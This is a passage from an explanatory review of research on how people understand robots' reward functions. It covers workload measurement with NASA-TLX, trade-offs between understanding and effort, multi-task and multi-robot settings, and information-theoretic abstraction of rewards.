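Corrected for guessing, a score of seven out of ten becomes (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. The correction makes group averages easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which individuals guessed. Asking more questions would help with that, but it would make the test longer and more tiring.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Workload is harder to score because there is no right answer to check against. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, therefore uses people's own ratings on six items, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Below are made-up ratings from a teacher who has just read the mug robot's weights and guided its arm.

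| Item | What the person rates | What might raise it in the mug task | Example rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | how much thinking, remembering and deciding the task took | more weights to remember | 60 |
| Physical demand | how much pushing, pulling and moving it took | a stiff or heavy arm | 30 |
| Temporal demand | how rushed the pace felt | a robot that times out while the teacher reads | 20 |
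| Performance | how well they think they did, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | a crossing that seemed to go wrong | 25 |
| Effort | how hard they had to work to do that well | working out a route from the weights | 45 |
| Frustration | how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | feature names that make no sense | 30 |

On the Performance scale, a high number means a bad result, which is the opposite of what many people expect. Someone who misreads the scale and gives themselves 75 for a good crossing would raise their average by more than 8 points.

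The simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings, which is 35 here. In the original procedure, people also compare all 15 pairs of items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times the person chose it. If this teacher chose mental demand five times, effort four, frustration three, performance two, temporal demand once and physical demand never, the same ratings would give a weighted score of 640/15, or about 43.

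Published scores can also differ in scale. Sanneman and colleagues plot workload on an axis that reaches 300, while both mug studies report overall averages below 30. The raw numbers can therefore be compared between conditions within one of these studies, but not across the studies.

### Measuring effort while it happens

People fill in the questionnaire after the task, so they rate their workload from memory. A teacher who struggled for ten seconds with the list of weights and then had an easy minute guiding the arm gives a single rating for both, so the researcher can't tell which part was hard. Sanneman and colleagues asked the six NASA-TLX questions after each scenario along with their tests of understanding, so some participants may have rated the effort of taking the tests as well as reading the explanation.

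A *secondary-task* measure gives the person a small extra task and uses their performance on it to estimate their spare capacity. For example, the teacher could press a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If responses take 400 milliseconds with no explanation on the screen, 500 with four weights and 700 with ten, the longer list probably takes more attention. This method measures workload while the teacher is reading and doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion of their own effort.

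The extra task also uses some of the capacity it is supposed to measure. A teacher may neglect the tone to concentrate on the weights, or neglect the weights to respond quickly, so researchers have to look at performance on both tasks. The type of task matters too, because in the multiple resource model, which Sanneman and colleagues describe, people have separate pools of mental resources that are used up independently. Listening for a tone may therefore miss some of the load from reading a chart, while a second visual display would compete directly with the chart.

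Some experiments give people additional tasks to create the conditions being compared, rather than as a secondary-task measure of workload. Sanneman's thesis, for example, varies *task complexity*, the number of tasks a person performs while receiving the explanation, to see how the results change.

Physiological measures record the body's response to effort without giving the teacher anything extra to do. Pupils tend to widen as a task gets harder, the variation in time between heartbeats tends to fall, and electrodes on the scalp can detect changes in brain activity. These signals can show when a display becomes demanding, but they also change for other reasons. Pupils respond to the brightness of the screen. Heart rate rises when a teacher pushes a robot arm around, so physiological measures suit a seated teacher reading a display better than one guiding the arm. People also differ at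 rest, so each person needs a baseline recording.

### What a workload score combines

A lower overall workload score can reflect less physical effort, with no drop in mental effort. In the mug study with paired choices, Merker and colleagues compared answering preference questions with demonstrating the task by guiding the arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. In an unweighted average of six items, that difference alone lowers the overall score by nearly 5 points, even if the mental work is identical. Merker and colleagues sensibly report physical demand separately, and conclude that the questions removed the physical effort with no evidence of added cognitive workload.

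The performance item can distort the workload score because it depends on how well people think they understood. A teacher who misreads the weights without noticing may report success, which lowers the score. One who reads them correctly and realises how poor the robot's reward is may feel they have failed, which raises it. Reporting mental demand separately as well as the total would help to separate these effects.

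NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task felt, without accounting for how many times the person did it. Five demonstrations and ten demonstrations could both be rated 28, although ten take about twice as long. In their study of targeted explanations, Merker and colleagues suggest that the practical benefit would probably be fewer demonstrations, which the ratings can't show when every session has the same number. They also timed the demonstrations, and a teacher's total time is a useful addition to the questionnaire.

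People also use the scale differently, so one person may rate an experience 40 and another may rate the same experience 60. Sanneman and colleagues allowed for this by giving each participant a separate baseline in their statistical model. Comparing the same person's ratings of two explanations is generally safer than comparing ratings from two different groups, especially small ones.

### No common unit

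Even with perfect measurements, understanding and workload would be in different units. Suppose users score 90 per cent on preference questions and 45 on workload with the full display of weights, but 70 per cent and 30 with an abstraction. The full display adds 20 percentage points of understanding and 15 points of workload, and neither scale determines whether the extra understanding justifies the extra workload.

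Dividing understanding by workload doesn't settle which explanation is more efficient, because the ranking can change with how understanding is scored. The abstraction gives 2.3 percentage points of understanding per point of workload and the full display gives 2.0, so the abstraction seems more efficient. When the same answers are corrected for guessing, the abstraction scores 40 per cent and the full display 80 per cent. The ratios become 1.3 and 1.8, so the full display seems more efficient.

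If one explanation produces less understanding and more workload than another, a designer can discard it without deciding how much extra workload a gain in understanding would justify. For other comparisons, Sanneman and colleagues suggest aiming for a desired level of understanding within a limit on workload. That limit has to be based on the job. A teacher at a quiet table with one mug robot might accept a workload score of 45, but might not if a second robot were carrying a pan of hot soup.

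## Does showing the whole reward function help as the reward gets more complex?

*Reward complexity* is the number of features in a reward. The full display has one line per feature, so the mug robot's display has four lines, and a robot that clears the whole table might need twelve. How much work the extra lines add depends on how the teacher uses them. Checking each weight against the intended one takes 4 comparisons for the mug robot and 12 for the table-clearing robot. Scoring three possible routes by hand takes 12 multiplications for the mug robot and 36 for the table-clearing robot. Working out the trade-offs between all n features means considering n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for the mug robot and 66 for the table-clearing robot.

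### The 2022 experiments

Sanneman and Shah tested the effect of reward complexity in their 2022 paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. They gave people a broad range of explanations for rewards of differing complexity, then measured reward understanding, workload and opinions of the explanations. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show how much better some explanations did or how many features are too many.

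Rewards with more features were associated with higher workload and lower understanding. One likely reason is that people stop reading. Sanneman and colleagues warn that people may take in only part of an explanation that contains too much, or none of it. A teacher who gives up after eight of twelve lines has in effect received a subset of the reward, made up of the features listed first.

The size of such a fall depends partly on the test. In feature sub-selection, a person who overlooks one feature scores 0.75 if the reward has four features but 0.9 if it has ten. A person who guesses at a feature ranking scores slightly lower on average with ten features than with four. Scores on two-option preference questions are easier to compare across rewards because the chance score doesn't depend on the number of features.

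Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but people may still have understood complex rewards less well than simple ones. In a made-up example, people answer 90 per cent of preference questions correctly after seeing the weights of a four-feature reward, and 65 per cent after watching a demonstration. With twelve features, the figures fall to 75 and 55 per cent, so the weights are still the better explanation even though people understand the reward less well.

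Workload was higher when people received full or nearly full information. The result for nearly full information suggests that designers won't reduce workload much by dropping one or two features from a long list. Replacing the list of numbers with a bar chart may not help either, because the finding concerns how complete the information is rather than how directly it is presented, and reward decomposition can also be complete.

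Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information. With complex rewards, they were also associated with lower workload and better user ratings, which makes sense because grouping saves more reading on a longer list. Sanneman and colleagues later described the abstractions as hand-crafted, so the result is stronger evidence for groups that a person chooses for the task than for groups that a computer generates.

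Sanneman and colleagues wrote in their 2023 summary of the study that abstractions effectively balanced workload and understanding. That is fair for someone who needs a working idea of a complicated reward, but it fits less well for a teacher looking for one wrong weight, who needs the detail that grouping removes and may accept an explanation that is harder to read. Sanneman reached a similar overall conclusion in the thesis, from experiments in several domains that also varied the number of agents and simultaneous tasks.

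### Why behaviour did not win

In the 2022 experiments, direct information continued to work well as features were added, and abstractions were second best. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah had set out their hypotheses, planned experiments in four domains, and predicted that explanations based on behaviour would do best in complex domains. Their prediction was reasonable given the weaknesses they saw in showing the full reward function, since a demonstration shows the plan already made.

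A likely explanation is that extra features also make behaviour harder to interpret. In the mug example, any laptop weight from 0 to 0.125 would have produced the swing over the keyboard. If a phone with its own feature sat beside the laptop, and the swing took the mug 0.4 closer to both, the robot would choose the swing whenever the laptop and phone weights added up to less than 0.125. Someone watching couldn't tell how the robot divided that total between the two objects, or whether it ignored both. The full display would gain one line for the phone, and the other lines would be as clear as before.

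The 2022 results don't rule out the prediction altogether, because a domain can be complex in ways other than having many features. A reward can also have features that no person can interpret, like the 109 raw numbers in the simulated mug task, or it can require planning many steps ahead. Behaviour might still be the better explanation in those cases.

### What each extra item costs

Research on human learning gives some idea of how soon a longer reward becomes a burden. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), participants learned which choices led to images that counted as goals, while keeping track of one to four pairs of goal and non-goal images. Among the 55 people who met the inclusion criteria, learning got steadily worse as the number of pairs increased. The researchers consider this pattern typical of working memory, the small store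 in which people hold information they are using.

That experiment is only indirect evidence, because nobody in it explained an agent's reward. But it suggests that even four items can interfere with learning when people have to hold them in mind and do something else with them. A teacher who can look back at a display has an easier job than one who must remember it while guiding the arm. The researchers also propose that a reward which is easy to compress moves into long-term memory sooner and frees capacity for learning, which would help explain why a good abstraction lowers workload.

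In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people checked whether a system's output was consistent with its input and an explanation. Any increase in the explanation's complexity made them slower and less satisfied, but adding lines or introducing new concepts slowed them more than lengthening existing lines or repeating terms did.

A later version of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), describes the explanations as sets of rules and calls the new concepts *cognitive chunks*. A chunk names a combination of conditions so that later rules can use the name. The researchers point out that this can shorten an explanation but gives the reader one more idea to process.

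Abstracting a reward involves the same trade-off. If a designer sorts twelve features into four groups, the teacher has eight fewer lines to read but up to four new concepts to learn. A group called "breakable things" would probably take little effort to learn because people already have the idea, but the teacher would have to look up the members of a group called "workspace factor 2" every time, which might be slower than using the original features. These experiments used rules instead of weights, so they don't show when the reading saved would outweigh the learning added for rewards.

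### Bars, maps and both together

The best-documented experiment on fuller explanations kept the reward the same and varied how much people saw. Anderson and colleagues built a strategy game in which an agent controlled a tank and, at each decision, had to attack a target in one of the four quadrants around it. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. Its reward had six types, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a town.

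The 124 participants, all recruited at Oregon State University, took a 20-minute tutorial and then worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. For each one, they predicted which target the agent would attack, said why, and then saw what it did. A control group got no explanation. A second group saw saliency maps showing which parts of the game the agent's estimates were sensitive to, a third saw reward-decomposition bars, and a fourth saw both.

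At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the descriptions against four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it favours attacking enemies over friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They also added a few points for finer details and deducted a few for mistakes.

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The variance table in the longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), implies an average gap of about 23 points between these two groups.

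The evidence that people needed both explanations is weaker than it may seem. One group can differ significantly from the control while another does not, even if the two groups don't differ reliably from each other. Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086). With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the bars alone.

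The two explanations drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who said the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. About half the participants saw each explanation, so both proportions are higher than expected by chance, although the second is based on few people.

The bars also helped people predict one of the agent's odd behaviors. It ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, and none of its six reward types covered damage to a tank. At the three decisions where an enemy tank appeared, both groups with bars predicted the agent's choices better than both groups without them. Most people expected the agent to protect a friendly city from the tank, much as the mug's teacher expects the robot to protect the laptop. A complete list of reward types can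 correct that kind of assumption by letting people see what is missing.

### What people said about overload

The extra understanding came with more mental effort. Anderson and colleagues had participants complete the NASA-TLX after the session. Those who saw reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). The difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation.

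People who saw both explanations also felt more rushed than the researchers expected from the separate effects of the bars and maps. The researchers calculated the expected rating by adding the increases in the bars group and the maps group to the control group's average, and the actual ratings were significantly higher. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in the time people took, which was longer than the equivalent sum at every decision. The group with both explanations contained only about a quarter of the participants but accounted for 63 per cent of the cases in which people ran out of time.

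The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. People with both explanations could look at a separate row of five maps for each of the 24 reward bars, while people with maps alone had a single row. The combined display therefore contained more than the other two put together. Some of the additional burden may have come from the extra maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

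One participant in this group wrote that "it was confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement". The confusion also affected predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups, and people with no explanation were the most accurate. At one of these decisions, a participant in the control group correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations considered the agent's health, which targets were friends, and the agent's preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant.

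At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without help. The researchers suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people can ignore them when the choice is obvious. But it is hard for a robot's teacher to know when the choice is obvious. Someone who wrongly assumes that the laptop affects the robot's reward will see no reason to open the display.

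Reading an explanation also took attention away from the game. When people justified their predictions, those who saw only the bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than any other group. Many of them predicted the next chart and worked backwards from it to the agent's move, which didn't necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers suspect the layout contributed, since the bars and the game map were in separate parts of the screen. A teacher studying a panel of weights might similarly stop watching the mug.

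A high workload score can therefore have different causes. Anderson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mental load. *Intrinsic* load comes from the difficulty of the problem itself, and *germane* load comes from learning what the explanation contains and applying it. *Extraneous* load is effort that contributes nothing, such as searching the screen for the relevant bar. Sorting a list of twelve weights by size, rather than showing them in random order, should reduce extraneous load without making the list less complete. NASA-TLX doesn't separate the three kinds, so the higher workload with full information in the 2022 study could include useful learning as well as wasted effort. If a better layout can reduce the wasted effort, designers may not need to remove any features.

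The agent's reward always had six types, so the experiment can't show whether a full explanation helps less as features are added. Reward bars are also less direct than the full display. The experiment still supports the broader tradeoff between understanding and workload, and it shows that an explanation can improve people's general account of an agent while making some of their predictions worse.

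### No replication yet

No known study from 2025 or 2026 replicates the 2022 experiments. This matters because the wider evidence on workload is mixed. Sanneman and colleagues cite some studies where making an AI system more transparent raised workload, others where it made little difference, and others where it lowered workload by giving people information they needed.

In the closest recent work, an October 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, 12 people taught a robot two tasks, with and without explanations accompanying its questions. The explanations significantly lowered workload (p = 0.002) and raised people's ratings of their own understanding (p = 0.026), but people's rankings of the versions they had tried showed no significant preference. The study did not compare a full display of the reward function with a shorter one, so the effect of complexity remains an open question.

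In their May 2026 study of targeted explanations, Merker and colleagues found no support for their prediction about workload. They note that workload was generally low, perhaps because the teachers were under no time pressure. Participants in the strategy game had a time limit for each decision, and some ran out of time. A long list of weights may therefore seem easier to use in an unhurried laboratory session than it would on a factory floor.

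## What changes when the teacher has other tasks or several robots to manage?

A teacher on a factory floor may have to supervise another machine, answer a colleague or keep to a schedule while a robot explains what it has learned. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah listed *situational complexity* as one of four kinds of domain complexity. It covers the number and difficulty of any other tasks a person has while receiving an explanation. In the experiments for a 2023 thesis, Sanneman varied the number of simultaneous tasks, calling this task complexity.

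### The thesis experiments

The 2021 plan included a navigation problem with threats and waypoints. In one version, people would only learn about the agent's reward. In the other, they would also monitor a robot crossing rocky terrain. The navigation problem would stay the same, so a difference in understanding would suggest that the extra task caused it. Sanneman and Shah predicted that the extra task would reduce understanding with every type of explanation. They didn't expect it to change whether people learned more from a description of the features or from a display of behaviour.

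The thesis experiments varied the number of features, simultaneous tasks and agents. Sanneman's conclusion about the tradeoff between complete information and workload draws on all the experiments together, so it doesn't separate the workload added by an extra task from that added by an extra feature.

Sanneman found that an abstraction has to suit its context, and a second task is part of that context. A teacher guiding the mug robot's arm needs to see the laptop's weight on a separate line. If the same teacher is mainly watching a second robot carry a pan of hot soup, they may only be able to use one line about how strongly the mug robot avoids people.

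More surprisingly, people gave better ratings to scenarios with higher *team complexity*, the number of agents sharing the required tasks. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few agents with complicated ones.

Some arithmetic shows why this could be true. Suppose clearing a table involves 12 features. A single robot doing the whole job has to trade them all off against each other, which makes 66 pairs. If three robots each do a third of the job with four features, a complete explanation still lists 12 weights, but each robot has only 6 pairs to trade off, or 18 in total. The advantage depends on keeping the plans separate. If each robot has three possible routes, the teacher has 9 routes to consider when the robots never meet, but 27 combinations when any robot can block any other.

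The finding concerns people's opinions, which can differ from their understanding or workload. It also applies to a fixed amount of work divided among more agents. A teacher who gets a second robot along with a second job has more to do, so the thesis result gives no reason to expect that teacher to be happier.

How people control a team of robots matters as well as how many robots are in it. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people steered a swarm by direct remote control and through a "shepherding" interface that relied on a helper robot and ready-made movements. Average workload was 9.66 with shepherding and 11.87 with remote control, on a 21-point version of NASA-TLX. Whether the swarm held together tightly or loosely made no significant difference. The study did not involve reward explanations, but its result fits the idea that workload depends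 on how many separate decisions a person must make.

### Why a second task should matter

Varrasi, Vagnetti and colleagues (2025), in *How Human–Robot Interaction Can Influence Task Performance and Perceived Cognitive Load*, describe cognitive load as the limited mental resources people use to carry out simultaneous tasks. Working memory is the clearest example. A teacher who is remembering when to check on the soup has less of it left for the mug robot's weights.

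According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource model, two tasks interfere with each other more when they draw on the same mental resources. Seeing uses different resources from hearing, processing words from processing spatial information, and perceiving and thinking from responding. The table applies the first two distinctions to the mug robot.

| Explanation | While watching a second robot (visual, spatial) | While answering a colleague (auditory, verbal) |
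|---|---|---|
| Weights on a screen (visual, verbal) | competes for sight | competes for words |
| Weights read aloud (auditory, verbal) | little direct competition | competes for hearing and words |
| Demonstration of a crossing (visual, spatial) | competes for sight and spatial thinking | little direct competition |

If the model is right, the best form of explanation depends on the second task. This conflicts with the 2021 prediction that an extra task would not change the choice between features and behaviour. The planned second task, monitoring a robot on rough ground, is visual and spatial, so it should have interfered more with demonstrations than with a list of weights.

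When the weights are read aloud, the teacher has to hold them in working memory, whereas a screen keeps them available. The table leaves out this drawback, which might be manageable with four weights but probably not with twelve.

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, distinguishes intrinsic load (from the material) from extraneous load (from its presentation). This distinction explains why a display's layout matters more when people are busy. Suppose a teacher has 100 units of capacity, understanding the weights takes 40, and finding them on a badly arranged screen takes another 30. The total is 70, so the teacher copes and the designer sees no problem. A second task that takes 40 units raises the total to 110. Rearranging the screen so that finding the weights takes no capacity would lower the total to 80 while keeping all the weights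 on the screen.

These numbers are invented, and they treat capacity as one pool, whereas the multiple resource model has several. They still illustrate why a test in a quiet room can miss a poor layout, since the teacher there has enough spare capacity to cope with it.

### Operators of several vehicles

Much of the evidence on explanations for busy people comes from military research on *agent transparency*, or how much an automated assistant reveals about its plans and reasons. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory divided transparency into three levels. At the first, the agent shows what it is doing and intends to do. The second adds its reasoning and the constraints it considers, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems. The third adds predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in the predictions. A reward explanation belongs mostly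 at the second level, because the weights are reasons for choosing one plan over another.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so accepting every recommendation was a poor strategy.

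More transparency improved performance, trust and usability ratings. Neither people's own ratings nor the objective measures showed an increase in workload, and responses were no slower. The researchers contrast this with earlier work, in which better performance came with more workload and slower responses. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also conclude from people's workload ratings that greater transparency doesn't have to mean more work for the operator. They found that adding uncertainty information to the interface did not increase trust any further.

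These results show that a busy person can benefit from an agent's reasons for recommending a plan. An operator choosing between two plans can use a reason immediately, but the mug robot's teacher has to turn four weights into a prediction about the arm's route, and then use that prediction to give a better demonstration.

### Novices and experts in Minecraft

The most useful experiments for this question are in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), which tested the same kinds of explanation on people who only watched an agent and on people who worked with it. The agent was a "cobot", a simulated collaborative robot in the game Minecraft. The person and the cobot had to put up a four-level house from 89 objects as fast as possible. Both could gather materials, but only the person could build.

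The cobot followed two small decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions that end in an action or a conclusion. It used the first tree to infer what the person was doing, and the second to choose its next action based on that conclusion. Each tree had four possible endings. The second tree changed as the house progressed, with five versions over the game.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a status line with a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the full decision trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask factual questions.

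Explanations made no significant difference to people's knowledge of the current situation, which they could already see from the views of both players. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the cobot made decisions, and the trees helped more than the status line. Only the trees significantly improved people's predictions of what the cobot would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 new participants built the house with the cobot. All had at least 20 hours of experience with the game. The researchers saw two clusters in how quickly people had built the house alone, and labelled 17 people experts and 13 novices.

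Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation. With the full trees, they were slower than with the status line and not significantly faster than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. The trees had given people the best understanding when they only had to watch, but didn't speed up either group when they had to build a house.

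Paleja and colleagues also varied how complete the explanations were. Half the participants saw only how the cobot chose its own actions, and the other half also saw how it interpreted the participants' actions. Experts finished significantly faster with the partial explanation, but novices showed no significant difference. This is one of the few direct comparisons of complete and partial explanations during another task, although the study split only 17 experts between two groups and the explanations described a policy rather than a reward.

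Sanneman and colleagues list this work among the studies in which explanations increased workload. The build times support that description, but scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly between the types of explanation or between partial and complete information. People may not have noticed the extra workload, or a questionnaire at the end of a long building session may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. With only 30 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

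Participants' ratings didn't match their performance either. Participants overall rated the cobot with the decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, even though the trees didn't help novices finish sooner and explanations slowed experts down. This is a reason to be cautious about the thesis result on larger teams, which also rests on ratings.

The split between experts and novices also calls for caution, because the researchers made it after seeing the build times. A replication would have to set the dividing line in advance. Their explanation for the experts is still plausible. The cobot was designed to be helpful, so an experienced player could probably guess what it would do, and reading about it took time away from building.

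A later study from the same laboratory supports the idea that the second task was the problem. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), 231 people predicted the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car, with no other task to do. They predicted it better with a decision tree than with text, although they found the text easier to use. Trees therefore seem to be good explanations for people who have time to study them.

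### Explanations when attention is divided

An explanation may let a person in a human-robot team stop watching the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) tested this by giving supervisors their own task while a robot worked autonomously. They measured *neglect tolerance*, or how willing people were to get on with their own task. Explaining what the robot was expected to do helped counteract the novelty effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar environment.

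Whether that is an improvement depends on the robot. A teacher who reads that the mug robot keeps its cup level and stays away from people might turn to other work without worrying, while the robot carries coffee over the laptop. The complete list would also include the 0.0 for the laptop, and a teacher who read that far should know to keep watching.

A robot can also communicate through *legible* motion, which makes its goal easy to infer. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), people put coloured stickers on easels in a hallway they shared with a robot. A separate group did the same while answering comprehension questions. The researchers predicted that legible motion would help the distracted group more, because even subtle signals would be useful when attention was divided. According to the title, distraction did change the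 effect of legible motion, so results from people doing one task may not apply to people doing two.

Even short messages take time to act on. In *Timing Matters*, 17 people played a game in which a brief cue showed them which colour of coin to collect amid distractions. They took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue and reported moderate mental demand. If each of a supervisor's ten robots sent one such message every 30 seconds, responding would take about 26 of those 30 seconds. A list of weights would take longer to use than a coloured word, so several robots would need limits on when they could display their full rewards.

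One solution is for the robot to adapt its explanations to the person's current workload. Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an attentive explainer* (2025) describes a robot that helped people with 20 medical tasks on a touchscreen. The robot estimated participants' performance and cognitive load from eye trackers they wore, and used these estimates to decide when to include negations in its explanations. People made fewer errors with this robot than with neutral instructions that didn't adapt.

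*Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to use complex explanations selectively. They tended to take listeners more effort to process. That effort could improve understanding when people had to shift their attention and revise their expectations, but negation helped only in some situations and mental states. The mug robot's teacher needs to revise an expectation about the laptop, so a complex explanation could be worth the effort. Repeating it after the teacher has corrected the error would add effort without improving understanding.

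### Does the explanation replace other work?

The findings on workload seem to conflict, but the studies explained different things.

| Study | What people received information about | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | recommended plans | no increase |
| Chen and colleagues | an agent's reasoning and uncertainty | no necessary increase |
| Paleja and colleagues | a policy | no significant difference in ratings |
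| *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* | how to do a task | processing costs tended to rise |
| Anderson and colleagues | action values split by reward type | mental demand higher with bars than with maps |
| Sanneman and Shah (2022) | the reward itself | higher with full or nearly full information |

In other studies, explanations lowered workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked on an optimisation task with one of three explanation formats. Adding an explanation reduced mental demand and effort, and people felt they performed better. The format made no significant difference to the overall workload score. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot that asked questions with and without explanations, and workload was lower with explanations.

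One way to reconcile these results is that information lowers workload when it replaces work the person would have to do anyway, and raises it otherwise. In its simplest form:

change in workload = effort of using the explanation − effort it saves

Time can serve as a rough measure of effort. Suppose the mug robot's teacher needs 10 seconds to read the four weights. Without them, a teacher who suspects a problem might watch three 20-second crossings, with the laptop in a different place each time. The display then saves 50 seconds overall. A colleague whose only job is to catch spills wouldn't have watched the extra crossings, so reading the display would just add 10 seconds to that person's work.

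The Minecraft build times fit this account well. Novices had to read a few words in the status line, but it saved them some of the work of figuring out the cobot. Experts didn't need to figure it out, so reading the line took effort and helped them little.

The vehicle study fits less clearly. Operators had to check the agent's recommendations anyway, so its reasons should have saved them effort, yet the study reports only that workload didn't increase. Reading the reasons may have taken as much effort as it saved. Operators may also have used the saved effort to check more carefully, which would help explain why they performed better.

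Anderson and colleagues' strategy game is a harder case, because the reward bars came with more mental demand even though they were relevant to predictions that everyone had to make anyway. The bars may have raised workload by giving people relevant information to think about, since participants with little information can guess quickly. Similarly, a teacher who never sees the robot's weights doesn't do the work of comparing them with the intended ones.

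The relevant comparison is therefore with the work people actually do without the explanation, which may be less than the job requires. This version fits the evidence better, but it can also explain any result after the fact. Researchers could say that the explanation replaced some work if workload falls, and that it didn't if workload rises. To make a testable prediction, they would need to find out what people do without the explanation before measuring its effect.

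An experiment with the mug robot could test this account. Some teachers would have to find out what the robot had learned wrongly, while others would only have to prevent spills. Half of each group would see the four weights, and everyone would press a pedal whenever a tone sounded. If the account is right, teachers looking for the error should respond to the tone faster when they can see the weights, while teachers watching for spills should respond more slowly.

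## Can a reward explanation be shortened without losing what matters?

A teacher who is also watching a second robot may have time to read only two or three lines about the reward, so someone must choose which details to drop. In the 2022 experiments, where abstractions did well on complex rewards, people grouped the features by hand. Sanneman and colleagues presented a way to automate the grouping at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They scored each abstraction on how much detail it contains and how badly it misstates the reward, then tested whether those scores predict people's workload and understanding.

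### Complexity and distortion

On an example map, a robot is equally likely to visit each of four squares, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, −0.6 and −1.0. An abstraction sorts the squares into groups and gives each group one value.

Its *complexity* is the number of bits that the group carries about the square. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four squares takes two such questions, so a full list costs 2 bits. Picking out one of two equal groups takes 1 bit, and a single group takes none. This differs from reward complexity, which counts features. In symbols, complexity is the mutual information I(X;Z) between the square X and its group Z. When every square belongs to exactly one group, it is

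I(X;Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

where P(z) is the probability that the robot is in group z.

*Reward distortion* is the mean squared error from guessing that each reward equals its group's average, which is the best guess for someone who knows only the group. If the two high squares form one group and the two low squares form the other, the guesses are 0.9, which is off by 0.1 for each high square, and −0.8, which is off by 0.2 for each low square. The distortion is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.025.

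| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| every square listed | 2 | 0 |
| 1.0 with 0.8, the others alone | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 with 0.8, −0.6 with −1.0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 with −0.6, 0.8 with −1.0 | 1 | 0.725 |
| all four together | 0 | 0.7475 |

Grouping similar squares halves the number of bits from 2 to 1 and adds very little error. Pairing dissimilar squares also uses 1 bit, but it is almost as uninformative as putting all the squares in one group.

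A reward explanation can sometimes be shortened without losing anything. One of the rewards in the FAccT experiments covered 25 squares but took only seven different values. Identifying a square takes 4.6 bits, but identifying its reward takes only about 2.5, so a map that merges squares of equal reward is much simpler and has no distortion.

Beyond that point, the number of bits sets a minimum on the average distortion. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes this minimum as the *distortion-rate function*. At 1 bit or less, no grouping of the four squares has an average distortion below 0.025. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related result for any model. Up to a fixed constant, an explanation can't be shorter than the minimum number of bits needed for the accuracy it achieves, so clever wording can't make up for missing information.

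### The information bottleneck

The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, looks for the abstraction that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here Y is the reward, and I(Y;Z), the *informativeness*, is the number of bits about the reward that the abstraction keeps. The weight β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher β produces fewer groups. This β is different from the one that measured a teacher's reliability.

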